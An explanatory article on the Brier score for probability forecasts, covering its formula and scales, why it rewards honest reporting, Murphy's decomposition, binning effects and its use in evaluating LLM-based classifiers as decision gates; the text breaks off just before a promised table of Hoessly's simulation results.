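# The Brier score: what it measures, how small labels distort it, and how it is used to compare language-model classifiers

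## What does the Brier score measure?

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Glenn W. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) to grade forecasts of rain. Medical statisticians now use it to evaluate models that predict a patient's risk of illness, and machine-learning researchers use it to evaluate classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. Many recent classifiers run on large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT.

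Some classifiers return a probability for each label instead of only a label. Suppose a company uses a classifier to find refund requests in its email. If the classifier answers only yes or no, the company has to treat every yes alike. If it also returns a probability, the company can pay a refund automatically at 0.97 and have an employee check an email that got 0.55. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, describe this arrangement as a decision gate, where software accepts the classifier's answer if its probability reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model or a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses two thresholds, so that software answers no below the lower one and yes above the upper one, and a person reviews the cases in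 between. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) gives the example of accepting answers above 0.9 and sending those below 0.7 to a person.

In the autumn of 2026, several developers released classifiers built for this job. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, call them decision models, which take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The company TypeSafe released one, Jev, on 15 September, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. OpenAI released a beta version of its Decisions API on 6 October.

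A gate works well only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. If the classifier gives 0.95 to a thousand emails and 95% of them really are refund requests, the company will wrongly pay about 50 people, and it can decide beforehand whether that is acceptable. If only 80% are, it will wrongly pay about 200, and it couldn't have predicted this from the classifier's output. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A classifier can be calibrated without being useful. If 10% of all emails are refund requests, a program that gives 0.1 to every email is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help sort them. Brier made the same point about weather forecasts, saying that the most useful ones are those near 0 or 1, provided that the observed frequencies match them. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the probabilities separate the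 cases. This is its main attraction, but it also causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the score.

### The formula and its scales

For a single yes-or-no label, the formula is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gave to the label in case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it doesn't. The documentation of scikit-learn's *brier_score_loss*, a function in a widely used Python library, has a small example with four emails and the label "ham" (email that isn't spam). The second and third emails are ham, and the four probabilities are 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The errors are therefore 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their squares are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, and the mean is 0.0375.

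The Brier score runs from 0 to 1. Answering 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25, because the error is always 0.5 and the score squares it. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) reports Brier scores between 0.128 and 0.374 for the raw outputs of LLMs on conflict data from Nigeria and Cameroon. The models at the upper end of that range scored worse than they would have by always answering 0.5.

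Brier's own formula was different. He let an event fall into any number of classes, of which exactly one occurs, and summed the squared errors over all of them:

P = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here fᵢⱼ is the probability given to class j on occasion i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if class j occurred and 0 otherwise. With two classes, the formula counts every error twice. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 also gives "no rain" 0.3, and if it rains, both numbers are off by 0.3. So Brier's original score is double the modern one for two classes. Its maximum is 2, which a forecaster reaches by always putting probability 1 on a class that doesn't occur.

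With more than two labels, it helps to add up the same squares in another order. Fix one label, and the sum over all cases is just the binary Brier score for that label, with every other label counted as "not this label". This is the one-versus-rest score, and the original Brier score is the sum of the one-versus-rest scores. A second example from scikit-learn has three items and three labels:

| Correct label | Probability of eggs | Probability of ham | Probability of spam | Sum of squared errors |
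|---|---|---|---|---|
| eggs | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| ham | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| spam | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| One-versus-rest score | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.060 | |

The mean of the last column is 0.147, and so is the sum of the bottom row.

People scale the multiclass score differently. By default, scikit-learn halves the score for two classes but leaves it on the 0-to-2 scale for three or more. Users can also set it to halve the score in every case, which would turn a three-class score of 0.147 into 0.073. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) divides by the number of classes. For the same predictions, this gives 0.049, the average of the three one-versus-rest scores. Among studies of LLM classifiers, Piccolo and colleagues use the 0-to-2 scale for their four emotions and *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* uses the binary formula, so their scores are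 not directly comparable. Below, "Brier score" on its own means the binary score for one label, from 0 to 1.

### Ten rain forecasts

Brier illustrated his score with ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain. It rained on three of those occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on the modern one. A single forecast that was off by 0.7 contributed more than half of that, because squaring makes one large error count for more than many small ones.

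Whether 0.095 is a good score depends on what a forecaster with no skill would have scored. Brier imagined one who can't tell one occasion from another and so gives the same probability every time. Because it rained three times out of ten, the best such forecaster always gives 0.3, which scores 0.42 on the original scale (1 − 0.3² − 0.7²) and 0.21 on the modern one. The share of cases in which a label applies, here 0.3, is its base rate, and always predicting that share is the base-rate forecast. The binary score of this forecast is the base rate times one minus the base rate (here 0.3 × 0.7).

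Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, gives the score of any constant forecast c when the base rate is d:

d(1 − d) + (c − d)²

A forecaster who always said 0.2 would have scored 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, which is equivalent to the 0.44 that Brier calculated on his scale. One who always gave rain a probability of 0 would have scored 0.30. The base-rate forecast is thus the best constant forecast. It is harder to beat than it may look, because it uses the frequency in the cases being tested. Brier noted that a real forecaster doesn't know that frequency beforehand and has to estimate it from past records. Even a good constant forecast therefore takes some knowledge. In Yates's example, most people have no idea how often borrowers default on personal loans, but an experienced banker does.

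The Brier skill score expresses the gain over this baseline:

skill score = 1 − (Brier score ÷ Brier score of the base-rate forecast)

For the rain forecasts, the skill score is 1 − 0.095/0.21, or about 0.55. A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no gain over the base-rate forecast, and a negative value means the forecasts were worse than the base rate. The skill score is the same on Brier's original scale because the factor of two cancels.

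An example from Yates shows why this extra step is useful. Diagnostician A scores 0.13 on a large pool of patients, and diagnostician B scores 0.23 on a different pool. A has the better (lower) score, but only 10% of A's patients had the disease, compared with 45% of B's. Forecasting the base rate for every patient would have scored 0.09 on A's patients and about 0.248 on B's. A's skill score is therefore −0.44, which is worse than forecasting 10% for every patient, and B's is 0.07, which is only slightly better than forecasting 45%.

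### Why honesty gets the best expected score

In 1950, Brier was concerned that forecasters were "playing the system". If the grading formula is poorly chosen, a forecaster can get a better grade by announcing something other than what he or she believes, and may end up studying the formula instead of the weather. Jolliffe and Stephenson call this misreporting "hedging" in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. A strictly proper scoring rule removes the incentive to hedge because its expected value is best only when the forecaster reports the true probability.

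The proof that the Brier score has this property takes three lines. Take one email, let q be the true probability that it is a refund request, and let p be the probability that the classifier reports. With probability q the label applies and the score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it doesn't, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= q − 2pq + p²

= q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

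where the last step adds and subtracts q². The first part, q(1 − q), doesn't contain p, so the forecaster can do nothing about it. The second part is a square, which is 0 when p equals q and positive otherwise. Any report other than q makes the expected score worse.

The Brier score is an average over cases, so it is also strictly proper for a whole set of them. Brier's original version with many classes is strictly proper too, because sums of strictly proper rules are strictly proper (Gneiting and Raftery 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Another strictly proper rule is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

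Squaring the errors removes the incentive to exaggerate. Jolliffe and Stephenson show this by comparing the Brier score with the mean absolute error. Suppose that q is 0.3. A forecaster who honestly says 0.3 has an expected absolute error of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while one who says 0 has an expected absolute error of only 0.30. Exaggerating lowers the expected absolute error for every q except one half. With squared errors, the honest forecaster expects 0.21 and the exaggerator 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

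An email already either is or isn't a refund request, so it is unclear what its "true probability" of being one could mean. Jolliffe and Stephenson dislike the phrase even for weather, and take q to be the forecaster's own belief, which can differ from one forecaster to the next. For a text classifier, q could also be the share of refund requests among emails that the program can't distinguish. The algebra is the same under any of these interpretations.

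Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. This is because the base rate in the denominator usually comes from the same cases as the numerator, so the outcomes affect both, and errors weigh more heavily when the sample happens to have a low or high base rate. The gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of cases grows, and Jolliffe and Stephenson add that it disappears if the base rate comes from separate data. The problem seems to matter with thirty test cases but very little with thousands.

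### Small errors and perfect forecasters

Moderate errors add little to the expected Brier score, q(1 − q) + (p − q)². An error of 0.1 in p adds 0.01, and an error of 0.3 adds 0.09, whether p is too high or too low.

Another is that a perfect forecaster, who reports q exactly every time, still expects to score q(1 − q). This is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance. Only if every outcome is certain does it fall to 0. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, suggests that a score of exactly 0 on clinical data is more likely a sign of a mistake than of a perfect model. (On text the suspicion is weaker, because the wording often settles which label applies.)

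Together, these two consequences mean that differences in the difficulty of the cases can easily outweigh differences in the quality of the forecasts. In Hoessly's comparison, misjudging a probability by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected score. But if the true probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the forecaster tracks it perfectly, the expected score rises from 0.09 to 0.16, a change seven times as large. Hoessly also ran 5,000 simulations of 1,000 patients each, using two medical models fitted to survey data. Perfect predictions of osteoporosis, which 7% of the people surveyed had, got a median score of 0.054. Adding 0.1 to every prediction raised the median to 0.064. Perfect predictions of smoking, which had a prevalence of 26%, got 0.168. The altered osteoporosis predictions therefore scored far better than the perfect smoking predictions, just because osteoporosis is rarer. Gneiting and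 Raftery conclude that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same cases.

The skill score corrects for the base rate but not for everything else that makes cases hard. Hoessly proves that a perfect forecaster's expected Brier score is at most p(1 − p), where p is the average true probability. When all cases have the same probability, the expected score equals this maximum, and even a perfect forecaster shows no skill. This is one reason statisticians split the Brier score over many cases into terms for calibration, resolution and uncertainty.

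### How it differs from accuracy

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is the more familiar measure of a classifier. Gneiting and Raftery show that it is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one. A forecaster gets the best expected accuracy by reporting its true probabilities, but it does equally well with any others that favor the same answer. A correct answer counts the same whether the classifier gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. The Brier penalty is 0.2401 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second. If the answer is wrong, the penalties are 0.2601 and 0.9801.

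Consider four classifiers that each answer yes or no for 100 emails and get the same 90 right. They differ only in the probability that they attach to every answer:

| Probability attached to each answer | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 90% | 0.242 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.090 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.098 |
| 1.00 | 90% | 0.100 |

The calibrated classifier has the best score, as it should. The last row also shows that the Brier score of a classifier that outputs only zeros and ones is its error rate. But the calibrated classifier, which outputs 0.90, scores only 0.008 better than the classifier in the third row, which outputs 0.99. A gate that accepts answers at 0.95 or above would accept all 100 answers from the classifier in the third row. Ten of them would be wrong, when its probabilities implied about one. The gate would accept none from the calibrated classifier, which is a big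 difference for the company that pays the refunds.

Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Schervish that explains the mismatch. It considers users who each act on "yes" when the predicted probability p exceeds their own threshold t, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. A user who acts wrongly has a loss of t, and one who wrongly fails to act has a loss of 1 − t, which makes t the right threshold for that user. If the label doesn't apply, the users with thresholds below p act wrongly, and the average loss over all users is p²/2. If it does apply, the users with thresholds above p wrongly fail to act, and the average loss is (1 − p)²/2. In both cases, the average loss is exactly half the Brier score.

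The Brier score measures how well a set of probabilities would serve users with all possible decision thresholds, weighted equally. A company with a threshold of 0.95 is one of these users. A classifier that attaches 0.90 to its answers and one that attaches 0.99 lead to different decisions only for users whose thresholds lie between those two numbers, or between 0.01 and 0.10 when the answer is no.

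## How does the score split into calibration, resolution and uncertainty?

Two classifiers can get the same Brier score on the same emails for different reasons. One may separate refund requests from other emails well but give them probabilities that are too high, while the other may give accurate probabilities that hardly differ from one email to the next. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that tells these cases apart by splitting the score into three terms:

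Brier score = calibration term − resolution term + uncertainty term

The calibration term measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so lower is better. The resolution term measures how well the classifier sorts cases into groups with different outcome frequencies, so higher is better. The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate.

### Deriving the three terms

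Siegert notes in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (2017) that Murphy's derivation was long and partly geometrical. Prati and Johari give a shorter one in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) that mostly involves adding and subtracting the same number.

Begin by putting all cases with the same predicted probability into one group. Group k has nₖ cases, all with the probability pₖ, and a share oₖ of them turn out positive. If the classifier gives 0.25 to 16 emails and 3 of them are refund requests, then nₖ is 16, pₖ is 0.25 and oₖ is 0.1875. Now take one case from the group, and add and subtract oₖ inside its squared error:

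(y − pₖ)² = (y − oₖ)² + (oₖ − pₖ)² + 2(y − oₖ)(oₖ − pₖ)

Averaging over the group removes the last part. The factor oₖ − pₖ is the same for every case, and the differences y − oₖ add up to 0 because oₖ is the mean of y in the group. The average of (y − oₖ)² is oₖ(1 − oₖ), which is the variance of the outcomes in the group. The group's mean squared error is therefore

oₖ(1 − oₖ) + (pₖ − oₖ)²

For the 16 emails, this is 0.152 + 0.004 = 0.156. A classifier gives every item in a group the same forecast, so the formula is the one Yates gives for a constant forecast.

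The Brier score is the average over all groups, each weighted by its share nₖ/N of the cases:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/N) oₖ(1 − oₖ)

The meteorologist Frederick Sanders had already reached this two-part split in 1963. The left-hand sum is the calibration term. The right-hand sum, which many authors call refinement, is the average variance of the outcomes inside the groups. It is 0 only if every group is entirely positive or entirely negative. Foster and Hart show in *Calibeating* that refinement is the lowest Brier score achievable by changing the probabilities assigned to the groups without changing the groups themselves.

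Murphy's version takes one more step, which uses the law of total variance. According to this law, the variance over all cases equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance of the group means. The outcomes as a whole have variance d(1 − d), where d is the base rate, and the group means are the frequencies oₖ. So

d(1 − d) = Σ (nₖ/N) oₖ(1 − oₖ) + Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − d)²

Solving this for refinement and putting the result into Sanders's formula gives

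Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − d)² + d(1 − d)

These are the calibration, resolution and uncertainty terms, in that order. With more than two labels, the same formula applies to each one-versus-rest score.

### What each term measures

The calibration term is the mean squared gap between predicted probability and observed frequency. If a classifier gives 0.95 to a group in which 80% of cases are positive, the gap is 0.15, and the group adds 0.0225 times its share of the cases to the term. The term is 0 only if every group's observed frequency equals its predicted probability.

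The resolution term measures the spread of the groups' observed frequencies around the base rate. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that it equals the variance the forecasts would have if each probability were replaced with the observed frequency of its group. It is 0 when all groups have the same frequency, and it can't exceed the uncertainty term. The probabilities pₖ don't appear in its formula, so they matter only for defining the groups. Prati and Johari give the example of a classifier that assigns 0 to every positive case and 1 to every negative one. Its resolution term is as high as possible, although its Brier score is 1, the worst possible.

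Yates gives a milder example with two market analysts. When Analyst A gives a 20% chance that a stock price will rise, it rises 20% of the time, and when A gives 70%, it rises 70% of the time. Prices always rise when Analyst B gives 20% and never when B gives 70%. If both analysts use their two forecasts equally often, A's Brier score is 0.185, with a calibration term of 0 and a resolution term of 0.0625. B scores 0.565, which is far worse, but B's resolution term is 0.25, the maximum. A client who noticed the pattern could use B's forecasts, but not A's, to predict every time whether a price would rise.

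Yates thought psychologists paid too much attention to calibration and too little to resolution. He cited Sanders's summary of years of weather forecasts, in which calibration contributed much less to the score than refinement did. Forecasts for four days ahead were worse than those for the next day, and most of the difference came from refinement.

The uncertainty term is the score of the base-rate forecast, so dividing the whole formula by it shows what the Brier skill score consists of:

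skill score = (resolution term − calibration term) ÷ uncertainty term

A classifier therefore beats the base-rate forecast only if its resolution term is larger than its calibration term. For Yates's diagnostician A, whose skill score was negative, the resolution term was 0.04 smaller than the calibration term. For diagnostician B, it was 0.0175 larger.

The names of the terms vary between authors, which makes published numbers easy to misread. Meteorologists call the calibration term "reliability", although a high value means unreliable forecasts. Sanders used "resolution" for what is now called refinement, which is better when low, whereas Murphy's resolution is better when high. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, calls Sanders's quantity "sharpness" and uses "refinement" for the variance of the forecasts themselves. It is safest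 to check the formula behind any of these terms that a paper reports.

### An example with 64 forecasts

Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* (2024) works through 64 forecasts that take only five values. The event happened 30 times, so the base rate is 0.469. The last two columns of the table below give the squared gaps multiplied by the number of cases in the group.

| Predicted probability | Cases | Positive | Observed frequency | Cases × squared gap to the prediction | Cases × squared gap to the base rate |
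|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.383 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 3 | 0.188 | 0.063 | 1.266 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 9 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.007 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 9 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.949 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.320 |
| Total | 64 | 30 | 0.469 | 0.738 | 3.925 |

Dividing the two totals by 64 gives a calibration term of 0.0115 and a resolution term of 0.0613. The uncertainty term is 0.469 × 0.531 = 0.2490. The score is then

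0.0115 − 0.0613 + 0.2490 = 0.1992

or, as Kolassa rounds the numbers, 0.199 = 0.012 − 0.061 + 0.249. Adding up the 64 squared errors directly gives the same result, 12.75/64.

Most of the calibration term comes from the eight cases with a forecast of 0, because two of them were positive. The 20 forecasts of 0.5 are well calibrated but add almost nothing to resolution, because their observed frequency of 0.45 is close to the base rate. The skill score is (0.0613 − 0.0115)/0.2490 = 0.20. Fixing the calibration completely would lower the Brier score by only 0.012, to the refinement value of 0.188. A bigger improvement would require telling apart cases that now have the same forecast, such as the 9 positive and 11 negative cases at 0.5.

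### The terms as differences between scores

Siegert found a simpler way to read the three terms. It compares the forecasts that the classifier issued with the base-rate forecast and with a recalibrated forecast, which replaces each probability with the observed frequency of its group. Siegert proves that Murphy's terms are differences between the Brier scores of these forecasts:

calibration term = score of the issued forecast − score of the recalibrated forecast

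resolution term = score of the base-rate forecast − score of the recalibrated forecast

uncertainty term = score of the base-rate forecast

In Kolassa's example, the issued forecast scores 0.1992, the recalibrated forecast 0.1877 and the base-rate forecast 0.2490. The calibration term is the amount by which recalibration would lower the score (0.1992 − 0.1877 = 0.0115). The resolution term is the amount by which the recalibrated forecast scores lower than the base-rate forecast (0.2490 − 0.1877 = 0.0613).

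The improvement is somewhat overstated, because the recalibrated forecast is graded on the same outcomes used to recalibrate it. It would usually do worse on new cases. Ferro and Fricker (2012) correct the estimated terms for this kind of bias in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*.

Resolution is always relative to a reference forecast, and an easy reference makes it look large. Siegert's version allows references other than the average frequency, which he considers a poor choice when something better is easily available. He would use whatever forecast people would rely on if they didn't have the one being judged. For a company that sorts refund requests, that might be an old keyword filter. His example uses forecasts of European summer temperatures and a relative of the Brier score for continuous quantities. When he replaced the long-run distribution of temperatures with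 a forecast based on the previous summer as the reference, the resolution term fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees, although the forecasts under evaluation were the same.

### Other proper scores split the same way

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that every strictly proper scoring rule splits into the same three terms. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had shown this for yes-or-no events in 1982, and Bröcker extended it to any finite number of outcomes. The proof needs two quantities. The entropy of a probability q is the expected score of an honest forecaster when q is the true probability. The divergence of p from q is the additional expected loss from reporting p instead. For the Brier score these are q(1 − q) and (p − q)², the two parts of the expected score in the proof that honesty pays. In general,

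expected score = average divergence of the issued probabilities from the group frequencies − average divergence of the base rate from the group frequencies + entropy of the base rate

The calibration term can depend heavily on the scoring rule. For Kolassa's forecasts, it is 0.0115 with the Brier score but infinite with the log score, because the forecaster gave a probability of 0 to two events that happened. The log score's uncertainty term is 0.69 and its resolution term is 0.13, in natural logarithms. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends Sanders's two-part split, calibration plus refinement, to all proper scoring rules.

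Bröcker also shows that if one set of forecasts is a function of another, such as the same forecasts rounded to the nearest tenth, its expected resolution term can't be higher. The rounded forecasts may still get a better Brier score if the original ones are miscalibrated, because rounding can happen to improve the calibration term by more than it worsens the resolution term.

### Continuous probabilities and bins

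Murphy's formula requires several cases to share each probability. Weather forecasters who gave their chances of rain in tenths met this requirement, but a classifier that returns 0.9137 for one email and 0.9142 for the next doesn't. If all the probabilities are different, each group contains one case and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. The resolution term then equals the uncertainty term, and the calibration term is the whole score, as Prati and Johari point out. For example, the four scikit-learn emails had probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and a score of 0.0375. The formula gives 0.0375 − 0.25 + 0.25, which is correct but adds no information about the classifier beyond the score itself.

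The usual solution is binning. The evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, often ten of equal width, and treats all the cases in an interval as one group. The average probability in the bin takes the place of pₖ. But the three terms then add up to the score of a different forecast, one that gives every case the average of its bin. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (2008), supply the two terms that make up the difference:

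Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance

The within-bin variance is the mean squared difference between each probability and its bin's average probability. The within-bin covariance is twice the average product of the probability's deviation from its bin's average and the outcome's deviation from the frequency of positive cases in the bin. It is positive if the classifier tends to give higher probabilities to the positive cases within a bin. Both terms are zero when all the probabilities in each bin are the same.

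The four emails show how this works with one bin per email, with two bins that meet at 0.5, and with a single bin for everything:

| Bins | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Within-bin variance | Within-bin covariance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.0375 |
| 2 | 0.0313 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0063 | 0 | 0.0375 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1119 | 0.3250 | 0.0375 |

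With a single bin, the three traditional terms add up to about 0.251, nearly seven times the actual Brier score. Stephenson and colleagues found the same effect in 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface at points along the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, but with a single bin the traditional terms came to about 0.25. The within-bin terms remained substantial with up to five bins. They expect that less skilful forecasts, or smaller sets of forecasts, could need even more bins.

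Researchers disagree about where the two additional terms belong. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution, because a one-to-one recalibration of the probabilities can't easily remove them. In the table, this "generalised resolution" would be 0.25, 0.244 and 0.213, which depends much less on the number of bins than the resolution without the two terms (0.25, 0.25 and 0). Siegert's score differences put them into the calibration term. With a single bin, this would make the calibration term −0.21, because replacing the four good probabilities with their common frequency of 0.5 would make the score much worse. When recalibration doesn't help, Siegert leaves the forecasts unchanged and counts the calibration term as 0.

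If users see only the binned probabilities, the three-term formula gives the exact Brier score of the forecasts they receive. Stephenson and colleagues mention that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts issued its seasonal temperature probabilities in seven categories. In such a case, the two within-bin terms together measure how much the binning changes the score.

### How the choice of bins changes the terms

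The calibration and resolution terms may be inaccurate even when the three terms combine to almost exactly the Brier score. Siegert turned the temperature forecasts into probabilities that each summer from 1983 to 2009 would be warmer than the one before, and grouped the 27 probabilities into five bins. The within-bin variance and covariance almost cancelled, so the three terms combined to within 0.0001 of the Brier score of 0.139. The calibration term was 0.022 and the resolution term 0.125. When Siegert instead recalibrated the forecasts with a smooth curve (a logistic regression), the terms were 0.010 and 0.113. With only four to eight summers in each bin, noise probably explains some of the larger calibration term from binning.

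A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the predicted probability, and it can change drastically with the number of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows this for forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins. The expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the absolute gaps between observed frequency and predicted probability in the same bins, also depends on this choice.

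Their solution, CORP, sets the bins from the data. It assumes that the observed frequency shouldn't fall as the predicted probability rises. An algorithm starts with one group for each distinct probability and merges neighbouring groups whenever the one with the lower probability has the higher frequency, until no such pair remains. The frequencies of the merged groups are the recalibrated forecasts, and Siegert's differences produce three terms that are never negative and combine to give the exact Brier score. If the frequencies already rise with the probabilities, the terms are the same as Murphy's.

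In Kolassa's example, events with a forecast of 0 happened more often (2 of 8) than those with a forecast of 0.25 (3 of 16). The algorithm merges the two groups into one with a frequency of 5 in 24, which lowers the calibration term from 0.0115 to 0.0112 and the resolution term from 0.0613 to 0.0610. The effect is much larger for Yates's Analyst B, who gave higher probabilities to events that happened less often. The algorithm would merge all of B's forecasts into one group with a frequency of 0.5, and B's resolution term would fall from 0.25 to 0. Prati and Johari describe this as a trade-off of the method. For a text classifier, it seems reasonable to assume that a label applies at least as often at higher probabilities, since the opposite pattern would usually be a sign of noise or a bug.

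Dimitriadis and colleagues used CORP to compare four ways of forecasting rain in Niamey in July to September 2016:

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre's weather model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Past rainfall frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Weather model after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
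| Statistical model based on data alone | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The weather model had the worst score, and a forecaster who always gave the base rate would have beaten it. But the model's resolution term was higher than that of past rainfall frequencies, so its forecasts contained information about individual days. After recalibration it would have scored 0.200, against 0.212 for the past frequencies. A user who looked only at the Brier score would have discarded the better source of information. With fewer than 90 forecasts for each method, though, differences of about 0.01 are weak evidence.

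### The Yates decomposition, which needs no bins

Yates's own decomposition avoids the choice of bins altogether. It is equivalent to putting all cases into a single bin, as in the last row of the table of four emails:

Brier score = d(1 − d) + Var(p) + (p̄ − d)² − 2 Cov(p, y)

Here p̄ is the average predicted probability, Var(p) is the variance of the probabilities, and Cov(p, y) is their covariance with the outcomes. Yates calls (p̄ − d)² a measure of "calibration-in-the-large", meaning whether the probabilities are right on average. He considers the covariance central to forecasting skill. It equals d(1 − d) times the difference between the average probability given to positive cases and the average given to negative ones.

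Yates applied the covariance decomposition to forecasts of 20 college basketball games by 38 people at two Michigan universities. The home team won 65% of the games. Only nine people scored better than they would have by giving the home team 65% every time, and 15 did worse than they would have by always answering 50%. With 20 forecasts per person, Murphy's groups would have been tiny, but the covariance decomposition could still identify two problems. People gave the home team a probability about 14 percentage points too low on average. Their forecasts also varied about ten times as much as needed to produce the small difference between their average forecasts for wins and for losses, so most of the variation was unrelated to who won.

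The formula is awkward to interpret because Var(p) raises the score, which suggests that forecasters should vary their probabilities as little as possible. But a forecaster who never varies them has a covariance of 0. Yates's advice was to minimise the variance given the covariance. Hebling Vieira rearranges the same quantities into three terms that are never negative, writing σₚ and σᵧ for the standard deviations of the probabilities and the outcomes:

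Brier score = (σₚ − σᵧ)² + 2(σₚσᵧ − Cov(p, y)) + (p̄ − d)²

The terms are 0 when the probabilities vary as much as the outcomes, correlate perfectly with them, and have the same mean. Applied to the best and the worst of Yates's forecasters, the formula gives:

| Term | Best forecaster | Worst forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Variance mismatch | 0.064 | 0.030 |
| Covariance deficit | 0.087 | 0.325 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0.025 | 0.014 |
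| Brier score | 0.176 | 0.369 |

The worst forecaster did better on two of the three terms, and lost because the forecasts had a slightly negative correlation with the results.

Hebling Vieira's conditions describe a perfect forecast, and they would be bad advice for a forecaster who can't be sure of the outcomes. Kolassa's recalibrated forecasts have a variance mismatch of 0.063, but spreading them further apart would worsen the Brier score, because no other probabilities for the same five groups score better. Calibration-in-the-large is a much weaker test than Murphy's calibration term. Kolassa's original forecasts average 0.484 against a base rate of 0.469, which gives a calibration-in-the-large term of only 0.0002. The forecasts of 0 were too low and the forecasts of 1 too high, and these errors mostly cancel in the average but not in Murphy's term, which is about 50 times as large.

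## Does a lower score mean more reliable probabilities?

A lower Brier score does not necessarily mean that probabilities are more reliable, or better calibrated. Suppose a label applies to half of all emails. A classifier that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another classifier answers either 0.99 or 0.01 and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but it scores only 0.098.

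The overconfident classifier has a calibration term of (0.99 − 0.90)² = 0.0081 and a resolution term of (0.90 − 0.50)² = 0.16. Both terms are 0 for the constant classifier. The overconfident classifier's ability to separate the emails lowers its score about twenty times as much as its overconfidence raises it.

Lane (2025) blurs this distinction in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. The review says that a lower Brier score means a well-calibrated model, but it also describes a classifier that always gives 50% on balanced data as well calibrated and not particularly useful. A low score does limit how bad the calibration can be, because the calibration term can't exceed the Brier score. Lane notes that the square root of the score is an upper bound on the calibration error. With a score of 0.01, the typical gap between probability and frequency is therefore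 at most 0.1, but with a score of 0.098 it could be as large as 0.31.

### Hoessly's five misconceptions

Hoessly, who simulated the predictions of osteoporosis and smoking, set out to correct five beliefs about the Brier score:

1. A score of 0 means a perfect model, and a perfect model scores 0.
2. The model with the lower score is better.
3. A low score means good calibration.
4. A score close to that of the base-rate forecast means a useless model.
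5. Reasonable predictions can't score worse than the base-rate forecast.

Nobody can observe a real patient's true risk, so Hoessly simulated patients whose risks were known. In each run, Hoessly drew every patient's risk from one of seven distributions, including those from the osteoporosis and smoking models, and then assigned the condition with that probability. The predictions were either equal to the true risk, 0.1 too high, 0.1 too high or too low at random, or off by a random amount of up to 0.2. Hoessly ran each combination with 300 patients and with 1,000.

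Some of the median scores with 1,000 patients are below, next to the score of the base-rate forecast.

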